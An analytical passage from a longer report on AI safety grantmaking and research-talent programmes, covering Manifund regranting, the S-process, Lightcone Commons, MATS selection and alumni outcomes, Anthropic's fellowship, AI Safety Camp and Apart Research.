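The evidence that regrantors backed people they already knew, or knew of, is stronger. Eight projects received 56% of the money. For six of them, at least one regrantor cited the recipients' earlier work in their published reasons. Ethan Perez, who gave Forethought $100,000, wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own research. For a seventh, Thomas Larsen had asked trusted people for references. Regranting is partly meant to work this way, with the regrantor's existing knowledge replacing a long review, but it disadvantages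 good applicants whom no regrantor has heard of.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-process (short for "simulation process"), no evaluator controls a budget alone. Each evaluator reads applications and, for each one they assess, draws a curve showing how much they value each additional dollar. The curve normally falls, since the first $50,000 might let a researcher work at all, while the fifth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office.

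Next, an algorithm cycles through the evaluators, giving out a little money on behalf of each (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The money goes to the project where that evaluator's curve is highest, given what the project has already received. The evaluators see the results, discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves. The funder can run the simulation with different amounts of money assigned to each evaluator, and settles on a division that reflects how much they trust each one.

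Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $40,000 each and are considering a sycophancy study and a course for beginners. They value each additional $20,000 as follows, on their own scale.

| Next $20,000 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Study, first | 10 | 9 |
| Study, second | 6 | 4 |
| Study, third | 4 | 1 |
| Course, first | 7 | 6 |
| Course, second | 3 | 5 |

Ana goes first and funds the study, which she values at 10. Ben also liked the study best, but it now has its first $20,000, and he values the second $20,000 at only 4. He funds the course instead, which he values at 6. On their second turns, Ana funds the study again (6 against 3) and Ben funds the course again (5 against 1). Each project ends up with $40,000.

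The funder can change the outcome without reading applications by giving more money to the people it trusts more. If it gives Ana $60,000 and Ben $20,000, Ana has a third turn. She values the study's third $20,000 at 4 and the course's second at 3, so the study finishes with $60,000 and the course with $20,000.

The falling curves stop two evaluators who strongly favour the same project from each funding all of it. They also let a project get some money when only one evaluator values it, which a majority vote would prevent. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators worked in three subject groups, and Tallinn was the only funder for each. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, evaluators often assessed applications from outside their own group.

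The fund also has something close to regranting. People with small budgets can make "speculation grants" before the evaluators finish, and an application normally needs one to enter the round on equal terms. The two groups sometimes disagree. In 2025, some speculation grants were larger than the amount the evaluators later recommended for the same organisation, and the fund paid the difference as a cost of moving quickly.

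### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and helped build the S-process software, opened the method to other funders in 2026. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, invited anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to join. Funders can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit anything, and can leave until the round is final. They then have two months to pay, and those who don't are barred from future rounds.

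Funders and evaluators each state the order in which they would spend their money. A funder can choose projects directly or fund an evaluator's choices. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one is giving $6 million and another $2 million, and both back a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project deserves only $200,000, the two split that amount three to one and the larger funder pays the rest, so they pay $350,000 and $50,000 in total.

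The rule is meant to address funders' incentive to wait for somebody else to pay for the obvious projects, which leaves them more money for their personal favourites. Splitting the bill reduces the cost of going first but doesn't remove the temptation to wait. In the $400,000 example, the smaller funder could pretend not to care about the project, leave the larger one to pay for everything and keep $100,000. The system therefore depends on people being honest about their preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, drew on four rounds as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and credited it with unusual success in getting everyone not to game the process. That success came among a small group of evaluators, mostly working for one donor, and may not continue if anyone can join.

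Lightcone charges funders 3% on top of each grant, and evaluators receive another 2% of the money sent through them, with discounts for large funders. Fees on the $400,000 grant would be up to $12,000 for the platform and $8,000 for evaluators. These fees seem low for a service that includes legal checks and payments, and most foundations would struggle to run on 5%.

However, the evaluators' fee rewards them for recommending grants. If seven evaluators each directed an equal share of $20 million, they would earn about $57,000 each. An evaluator who told funders that most applications were poor and that they should keep their money would earn very little. Since funders decide whom to trust, evaluators also have a reason to agree with the richest funders. Paying evaluators by the hour would avoid both problems, but it would reward slow work.

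Before the first round, Habryka expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors, the closing Long-Term Future Fund and a related fund accounted for most of the rest. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now announces that the round's grants are decided. The earlier sums are only offers, and any of the funders could have changed their contribution or withdrawn.

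According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page, a grant becomes public if the funder or an evaluator chooses to publish it. Donors who want privacy may give more under this rule, but it will be harder for outsiders to check what the money achieved than on Manifund, where every grant is listed with its amount and often a reason.

### Is it faster?

Spreading grant decisions among many people is probably faster than ordinary charitable grantmaking. Lightcone Commons says that the average charitable grant application takes more than six months, while its own first round closed to applicants on 23 August and was due to produce recommendations on 23 October. Payment could take another month. But the Long-Term Future Fund, the supposedly slow central committee that these programmes were meant to improve on, had a median response time of 29 days in 2023.

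One reader complained that with rounds every three months and a two-month review, applicants would wait two to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed closing date, that the average wait would then be about two months, and that monthly rounds might eventually cut the wait to two or three weeks.

Until then, fast funding depends on what Lightcone calls direct grantors, who resemble Manifund's regrantors. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 today and the next round awards it $40,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. The researcher can start work months earlier, and the grantor can give the $10,000 to another project. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget isn't refilled. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get part of their funding within two weeks,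 though he expected few direct grants in the first round.

The arrangement is clever, but it rewards direct grantors for predicting the evaluators' consensus. They keep their budgets by backing projects that the evaluators will later approve, and Habryka encourages funders to give more to grantors whose grants the evaluators rate highly. Grantors who respond to these incentives will get projects started sooner, which is valuable to someone living on savings, but most of those projects would have been funded anyway.

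Manifund publishes grant dates but not how long applicants waited, so its speed is hard to judge. A regrantor can approve a request on the day it arrives, and one $500 grant in October 2025 was for emergency travel to a conference. A month later, the same regrantor gave $1,000 for a poster presentation, in a grant labelled retroactive in its title. Unless the presenter had been counting on the money, that grant can't have made the presentation happen.

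### Does it make funding more diverse?

Manifund supports a wide range of projects, including a musical about AI safety that a committee might well have rejected. Of the 88 projects funded in 2025, 63 had a single regrantor behind them, but those 63 received only 36% of the money. The other 64% went to the 25 projects that each had at least two supporters.

Decision-making was also less spread out than the number of regrantors suggests. Fourteen people made grants in the 2025 cycle, but Nanda and Joel Becker were responsible for about 40% of the money. Ryan Kidd made 38 grants averaging under $6,000, including all of those for travelling to or presenting at conferences. Without Kidd, the scheme would have done much less for individuals with small requests. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on which regrantors Manifund picks and how they like to work.

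Several regrantors supporting one project may be duplicating effort. Five people each had to form an opinion of Forethought, and four gave $10,000 apiece to Transluce, a group working on oversight of AI. Several opinions are worth having if they are independent, but not if they come from friends persuading one another, and public comments make it difficult to tell which has happened. Lightcone reduces another kind of duplication by importing applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so that applicants don't have to write the same thing three times.

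Lightcone has also removed a safeguard for applicants the evaluators don't know. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects every evaluator to skim all the applications in a round, and at least one to investigate each of them. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can skip any application. Staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars, and a busy evaluator may never look at one with two stars. Skipping applications saves evaluators time and lets them focus on subjects they know, but an unknown applicant could be turned down without any evaluator having read the proposal. However, Lightcone no longer requires a speculation grant, which was itself a barrier for people without connections.

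Conflicts of interest are common because the field is small. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four Manifund regrantors in the 2025 cycle. One of them, Lauren Mangla, disclosed working for an organisation that had joint projects with Lightcone. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, whose essay argued that the field wastes capable newcomers, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He acknowledged on Manifund that he had meant the money for individuals studying scheming AI. Both were open about these facts, which is to Manifund's credit. Hobbhahn's grant also shows how easily money meant for unknown individuals can go to a well-known organisation.

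Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone, chooses the evaluators for Lightcone Commons and is one himself. He also managed money at the Long-Term Future Fund. When that fund, which was closing, decided to send most of its remaining balance through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The waiver is worth $100,000 on $2 million. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* approved of the waiver but pointed out a larger problem, that evaluators may favour friends and former colleagues without noticing, which waiving fees doesn't fix.

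Having more evaluators also does not mean having more donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 60% of the money tentatively listed for Lightcone's first round. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who runs Manifund, suspects that both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the value of AI companies collapsed. In that case, even a dozen evaluators with different opinions would all lose their budgets at once.

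### Projects that others have turned down

When several funders have already rejected a project, a regrantor has to judge whether it is an overlooked opportunity or a bad idea. The risk is adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money are on average worse than the ones already funded. Nanda considered this risk before giving $60,000 to a fellowship for people who want to write about AI, and concluded that the fellowship had simply "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". Larsen said much the same of Lightcone, which many of the usual funders won't support.

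Both may be right, but letting more people approve grants on their own raises the risk of a serious mistake. Suppose a project would do harm, perhaps by publishing a dangerous method, and each of 14 regrantors has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If they judge independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one will fund it. A committee that needed a majority would almost never fund it.

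The same calculation is the best argument for regranting. A brilliant project that only one expert in twenty would recognise also has a 51% chance of finding a supporter among 14, and almost no chance with the committee. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. The case for letting one person decide is strong for a conference trip or a small study of an existing model, where the worst likely outcome is some wasted money. It is much weaker for research with dangerous applications, or for an organisation that will have power over young people's careers.

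Lightcone Commons has no vetoes. Habryka wants funders who disagree strongly to be able to share the cost of whatever they do agree on, and a veto would let the most cautious participant block the others. Instead, evaluators normally let all the funders read their assessments, so a funder interested in a project can find out why others decided against it. Sharing assessments should catch honest mistakes about the research, but it is less likely to bring out allegations about someone's conduct, because people are reluctant to write those down where dozens of others can read them.

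In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave many regrantors large budgets. It shut down when FTX collapsed that November. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) sensed that a similarly freewheeling period might have returned and asked which of the earlier grants had done the most harm, leaving aside the fraud at FTX. Young wanted somewhere for people to report concerns, but admitted that it might discourage people from speaking or taking risks. Chen suggested a kind of court for the AI safety community, whose findings funders and event organisers could all use.

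## MATS: paid research fellowships with mentors

A capable newcomer whom no regrantor has heard of can become known by spending a few months on a project with an experienced researcher, who can then vouch for the work. The largest programme that arranges this is MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London. It started in late 2021 and counted 631 alumni when it invited applications for its winter 2027 cohort.

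### What a fellow receives

Most fellows work on their own project, which they decide on with a mentor in the first few weeks. The mentors come from frontier companies, government institutes and nonprofits. According to *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026), some mentors concentrate on technical details, while others mainly discuss how to frame the research. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps when a project stalls and can advise on publishing or job applications. In the sycophancy study, for example, the mentor might point out the missing control, and the research manager might notice that the fellow had spent three weeks tidying code.

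Fellows seem to value mentorship more than research management. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what research management was worth to them, the median answer was $1,000, or roughly a week's stipend. In a later alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows.

MATS gives fellows free housing, meals, travel and office space. In summer 2026, it also offered each fellow a $15,000 living stipend and $12,000 for compute over the whole programme. For the autumn, it switched to monthly rates of $5,000 for living expenses and $8,000 for compute. For winter 2027, it raised the monthly rates to $6,400 and up to $16,000, respectively.

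| Cohort | Length | Stipend per week | Compute per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $1,150 | $1,850 |
| Winter 2027, technical projects | 12 weeks | $1,480 | up to $3,690 |

The stipend has risen slowly, from $4,800 a month in summer 2023, while the maximum compute budget nearly quadrupled in under a year. A winter fellow who uses the full budget will spend about $44,000 on compute, two and a half times their total stipend. The autumn cohort was shorter because MATS had moved to three cohorts a year. MATS also added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations, so a growing part of the programme is outside alignment research.

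Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's research plan and poster. About three quarters of fellows continue, and by early 2026 these extensions accounted for about 60% of the time people spent in the programme. MATS is therefore closer to a year-long research job than to a summer school. From winter 2027 the extension pays $7,680 a month, so a 12-month extension pays about $92,000.

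### Choosing 126 people from 2,203

The summer 2026 cohort, which MATS calls 10.0, was the first to use one central review for all applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, a success rate of 5.7%. A language model first screened out the applicants who clearly fell short, about one in ten. MATS then used a language model to grade the remaining 1,991 against written criteria, and those grades largely determined who advanced.

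The 804 people who reached the last stage chose which mentors to apply to. Mentors invited many of them to an interview or a work test, then ranked 189. Two thirds of those received offers, and the other 63 went on a waiting list. The same source elsewhere gives the number at the last stage as about 600, which presumably includes only those who advanced on their grades, since MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes for applicants whose grades were too low.

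Some mentors select applicants in their own way. Neel Nanda has them spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described this in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd liked such tests because they come as close as possible to the actual research, but said they were harder to run for other kinds of project.

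These details come from *MATS fellow selection*, a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and is not on the programme's main website, but MATS (2026) almost certainly published it. The collection draws on five cohorts of applications and on mentors' private evaluations of their fellows, and ends with advice on choosing the next cohort. An AI agent probably did much of the work, since the technical notes mention a settings file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

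The collection's numbers are valuable, but its commentary is careless, so the tables are the safer source. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but in its table the share falls from 44% to 35%. Another page states that the lowest-scoring 60% of applicants for experimental projects "essentially never" reached the last stage, but its table shows that between 16% and 31% of them did.

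### How the formula treats people from other fields

Three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, for people who want to run experiments. MATS gives each of them a score from 0 to 4:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution mark is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS multiplies the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's research experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

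An applicant might score 4 (the top mark) for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Their technical mark would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7. MATS would count their research as direct if it was on language models, and presumably as distant if it was equally good research on ocean currents.

| Part of the score | Language models (direct) | Ocean currents (distant) |
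|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.50 × 4 × 1.0 = 2.00 | 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Technical execution | 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.95 | 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.95 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Total | 3.40 | 2.60 |

The oceanographer loses 0.8 points. Even with perfect marks for everything else, an applicant from a distant field can score at most 3.20, which is less than the language-model researcher scores with a mediocre engineering mark. According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth of applicants by score, 8% of the next fifth and at most 3% of the rest. Depending on how other applicants score, a drop of 0.8 could easily move someone from the first group to the last.

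There is a reasonable case for the rule, since a fellow who spends six of twelve weeks learning how language models work has only six left for research. But MATS also says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. The Alignment Project tried to attract such researchers too, but only those who were already professors. MATS accepts younger people (the median fellow is 27, and a fifth have no degree yet, according to Kidd), but it rates applicants lower if they have worked in another field.

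MATS chose the weights and multipliers by judgement and tested them afterwards. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* uses data on 480 applicants who reached the last stage, 65 of whom mentors ranked, to find the weights that would have best predicted the mentors' choices. Research skills would get slightly more weight than they do now (57%), mathematics would get much more (23% instead of 7%), and machine-learning engineering, currently the biggest technical component, would get none. Changing the multipliers made almost no difference to the predictions.

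This supports the multipliers less than it seems to. The test measures whether mentors prefer applicants with relevant experience, and unsurprisingly many do. It can't show whether the oceanographer would have done good research, because most people with similar backgrounds never reached a mentor.

MATS examined how well applications predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows' work in three cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, a timed coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to those ratings. This is partly to be expected, because the sample includes only people who did well on the test. But applications as a whole explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts.

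### What alumni reported in 2024

In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reasonably counts both groups as working on alignment, for a total of 78%, but researchers living on short grants are in a very different position from those with salaries.

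The response rate was 46%, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and 85 of them did not reply. The true share working in alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, though alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to fill in the form. Any single estimate would be unreliable without knowing what the other 85 were doing.

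About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme. The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. MATS also asked whether the work would have happened anyway, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. This result is nearly useless because it combines the two answers. A fellow who thinks there is a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly choose "possibly", and so could one who thinks the chance is 50%.

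The answers about speed are more informative because they are less favourable to MATS. Only 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Just 8% thought it had made the work much better.

Not everyone was glad to have gone. One former fellow felt the programme had slowed their involvement in AI safety, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. A third fellow would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

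### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it could match to application records. MATS has not published a response rate, but it counted 446 fellows at the end of that year, so probably a little over a quarter replied. Combining the results across cohorts shows that about 64% had published something since the programme, close to the 2024 figure even though many had only recently finished.

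The employment figures are confusing. Adding up the table gives 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least three quarters of respondents must be in both categories. In the newest cohort, all 18 respondents are counted as being at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. The analysis defines neither category. Perhaps "frontier lab" includes any company that works on AI, or anyone who had a mentor from a frontier company. Until MATS explains the figures, the 81% is not a reliable measure of how many fellows join frontier companies.

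According to the written conclusions, the main benefits were connections and a stronger CV, and alumni named skills less often. But skills come first in the table, with 32 mentions against 30 for the CV and 24 for connections. The conclusion is partly supported if the CV, connections and a mentor's reference are counted together, for a total of 75 mentions. On that reading, alumni credit MATS more with making them employable than with making them better researchers, though the two are related.

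That would fit Kidd's statement in the interview that organisations had money and vacancies but found it extremely hard to hire people good enough to justify the extra management. A newcomer therefore needs a finished piece of research and a reference from someone employers trust, and MATS provides both.

### More outside researchers, or recruits for the companies?

According to the latest figure, 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Earlier in 2026, MATS gave a figure of 80% for those who had graduated before 2025. The newer figure includes people who had graduated less than a year earlier, some of whom were no doubt still looking for work. Both figures combine jobs at frontier companies with jobs elsewhere, and research with other work, so we can't tell from them whether MATS adds to alignment research outside those companies.

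For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, a third of whom were from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies but outside their safety teams. Clay acknowledges judging by eye who counted as working in safety, and people who left the field may be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

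MATS's own survey gives a similar number. The headline figure was that 1.4% of respondents, or one person, worked on making AI more capable. According to a correction to the report, two more such people replied too late to be counted, and including them would bring the share to 4%. Two of the three were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a new model, although one of them combined this with alignment work.

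Few fellows therefore seem to end up building more capable models. Those who join the companies' safety teams, whom Clay's 4.5% leaves out, raise a harder question. The companies have many ways to attract them. Many mentors work there, and a good reference from an Anthropic researcher presumably helps most at Anthropic. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. A commenter on an earlier report, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, worried that MATS had produced a culture and a set of fellows disproportionately oriented toward working at the big companies.

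MATS sometimes writes as if joining a frontier lab were the natural next step for its alumni. In August 2026 it announced a Residency, which will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. It invited applications from, among others, alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". The phrase is odd because MATS could be just as proud of the researchers it supplies to other organisations.

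However, fellows do research outside frontier companies while at MATS, for about nine months in total with a typical extension, and most survey respondents had published something. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have helped found AI safety start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would almost certainly not have happened without MATS. One organisation that trains and employs outside researchers for years could offset the loss of quite a few fellows to Anthropic. A junior researcher may also learn more on a company safety team than anywhere else.

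Whether it is a loss when fellows join AI companies depends on what a donor wants. A donor who simply wants more alignment research, which is what MATS openly aims for, should not mind who employs the researchers. But if a donor wants people who can criticise the companies without risking their jobs, funding a fellow who then joins one subsidises that company's recruitment. That donor should ask what share of alumni work on company safety teams before giving anything.

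### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, a frontier company, runs its own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research* described a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose. The stipend is $3,850 a week, more than two and a half times what MATS will pay in winter 2027, though MATS also covers housing and food. The compute budget is about $15,000 a month.

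Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and much of it is useful to people elsewhere. One group released tools for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Another discovered subliminal learning, which a Manifund regrantor later paid an outsider to study. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for graduate students, fellows mainly use open-weight models and public interfaces. That is rather encouraging for outside researchers, because if fellows can do this work without special access to Anthropic's models, much of their advantage over outsiders must come from the mentor and the money.

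More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reported that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received an offer. If the 35% held for all 200, about 70 people would have joined, compared with the roughly 90 technical safety staff McAleese counted at all the frontier companies in 2025. The four-month programme gives Anthropic a way to assess potential hires and also produces papers. This is fair, since the company pays for it and is open about the results, but the programme adds to outside research mainly through what the fellows publish and through the fellows Anthropic doesn't hire.

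### Would they have got there anyway?

These figures don't show how many fellows would have become alignment researchers without the programme. The invented fellowship placed 66% of its fellows even though it taught them nothing. MATS reports 75%, but it accepts only one applicant in eighteen, so selection could explain much of that rate.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, had published about their results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, found that none had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the most open of the 17.

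Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of respondents to the 2024 survey would have come to MATS without a stipend. These respondents didn't need the money, but they might still have needed the mentor, and even an unpaid place includes a room in Berkeley and introductions to many potential employers. Their willingness to come unpaid therefore doesn't seem enough to support the argument that they would probably have entered the field without MATS.

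The proposed remedy is a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 3.0. Applicants with 3.05 and 2.95 are almost equally good, and luck largely decides who gets in. If 70% of those just above the cut-off have a full-time AI safety job eighteen months later, compared with 50% of those just below it, the programme probably caused most of the difference. The evaluator needs only the old scores and public profiles, although the programme would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their data.

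For MATS, the better comparison is between the 126 people who received offers in 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. At least one mentor thought each of those 63 good enough to rank, and the evidence on mentors' ratings suggests that nobody can predict very well which of two strong applicants will do better research. The cut-off on the composite score is the wrong one to use because it only decides who can apply to mentors. Mentors rank fewer than a quarter of the people who clear it, and even fewer are admitted.

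One cohort would not be enough. If 70% of the 126 and 55% of the 63 had jobs in the field, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Three cohorts of that size would reduce the margin to about 9 points. MATS would also have to allow for waitlisted people who reapply or go elsewhere. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. If most of the waiting list ended up at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next best option. That would help a donor choose between the two programmes, but not decide whether fellowships work at all.

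It would also provide little evidence about the best fellows, who were never near the cut-off. Much of a programme's value may come from a few people like Hobbhahn. A waiting-list comparison can't show whether they would have succeeded without the programme or are the people who benefit most from a good mentor at the right moment.

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, even if some would have entered the field anyway. That is a sensible goal, and the same comparison would test it, because how long someone took to get their first job in the field is as easy to look up as whether they got one. Kidd opposed choosing fellows by lottery because time was short and weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. But looking back at a waiting list from 2024 would take no mentor time.

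Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was working on a new analysis of its own. A Coefficient Giving staff member argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that such programmes have had large and predictable effects, citing the foundation's surveys and many conversations with people in the field. Those people may be right about what influenced them, but the foundation's surveys have the same weakness as MATS's own surveys.

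The comparison matters more as the number of fellowships grows. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese found working in the entire field a year earlier. Żurek's review of the job market, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), suggests that the field is short of senior people, especially mentors and managers. If so, many of this year's fellows are competing for the same junior posts, and some placements will only displace other candidates.

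## AI Safety Camp and Apart Research: part-time research open to newcomers

AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, and Apart Research, a nonprofit that began around the end of 2022, let people try research from home in about ten hours a week. MATS, by contrast, turns down most of its applicants and requires those it accepts to spend about three months in Berkeley or London.

### How the camp forms its teams

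AI Safety Camp selects research projects before it recruits participants. For the 2026 edition, it invited proposals from anyone with some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation or a previous camp. The organisers helped applicants improve their plans and judged only the improved versions. Newcomers then applied to the projects they liked, and each project lead chose a team.

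AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* ran from January to April 2026 and offered 27 public projects. Participants had to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Two years earlier, 130 people had joined 26 projects, an average of five per project. Five people working ten hours a week for 13 weeks would put in 650 hours, about four months of full-time work for one person. The sycophancy experiment needs about that much, though five beginners would lose some of the time to coordination.

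Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, argues that leading a project is much easier than being a general mentor. The camp can therefore accept unknown leads, and it doesn't compete with MATS for the few well-known researchers. Leads have to work on the project themselves, which partly makes up for their inexperience.

Participants may not lose much without an outside mentor. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes interviews with people from earlier camps, where teams had outside mentors. Most mentors understandably didn't put in long hours, so the participants made the decisions and the mentors helped mainly by proofreading the final report.

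Not all the projects are alignment research. Linsefors accepts almost any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent explanation of how it would reduce AI risk, and a limited downside. Remmelt Ellen, the other long-standing organiser, believes that nobody can make highly capable AI safe, and selects projects that aim to stop its development. The first 2025 result that AI Safety Camp lists is a project to expand the campaign group PauseAI, and the 2026 projects included a YouTube channel (AI Safety Camp). A donor who wants to pay only for alignment research would need to fund individual projects.

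### Apart's route from a weekend to a paper

Apart starts with a weekend hackathon in which teams have 48 hours to produce a short research report. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the teams behind the best 5–20% of projects to the Studio, where they spend about five weeks developing their idea into a proposal. About 40% of Studio participants continue to the Fellowship, which lasts 12 to 24 weeks and aims at a peer-reviewed paper. Roughly two to eight of every 100 hackathon projects reach the Fellowship.

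Apart uses the hackathon report as the application, and applicants don't need a degree or a reference. The oceanographer who loses 0.8 points under MATS's formula would lose none here, although a 48-hour deadline favours people who already know the tools. About three quarters of participants in the later stages have jobs, and the median participant has 4.3 years of professional experience. Research project managers do most of the supervising and experts advise occasionally, so Apart can take on teams without finding a mentor for each one.

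By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, who had submitted 485 reports. At three people per report, about 1,450 participants finished one, so most probably dropped out before the end. Apart also counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations.

Apart Research's best individual cases are impressive, but it chose them from thousands of people, and some of these alumni would have found another way into the field. An entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Apart says a hackathon in March 2024 was largely the reason. Another alumnus, Luke Marks, estimated that the Fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years.

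Because Apart scores hackathon submissions, it could find out by comparing teams on either side of the Studio cut-off, pooled over many hackathons.

SPAR is a third part-time, remote programme, but like MATS, it relies on mentors who already work in the field. More than 120 mentors signed up for spring 2026. If mentors are as scarce as Hobbhahn and others say, this suggests that many experienced people who won't take on a full-time fellow will supervise someone for about an hour a week.

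### What part-time research costs

The part-time programmes provide far less than MATS or ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, UK. ERA offers much the same package as MATS, including a desk, a mentor and meals during working hours.

| Programme | Length | Time | Place | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 10 hours a week | Online | None, or only for low-income countries |
| Apart Fellowship | 3–6 months | At least 10 hours a week | Online | None by default |
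| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full-time | Cambridge | £10,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | Berkeley or London | About $17,800 |

At its cheapest, the camp costs about $600 per participant, so one MATS stipend would pay for 30 places. The gap is smaller per hour of research. A camp participant works about 130 hours, which comes to less than $5 an hour, while a MATS fellow working a 40-hour week costs about $37 an hour before housing and compute.

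Much of the saving comes from participants working unpaid. If their time is worth $20 an hour, each contributes $2,600, more than four times what the camp spends on them. Unpaid work is no hardship for a well-paid engineer who would otherwise be reading about AI in the evenings, but it may well rule out someone with a second job or small children.

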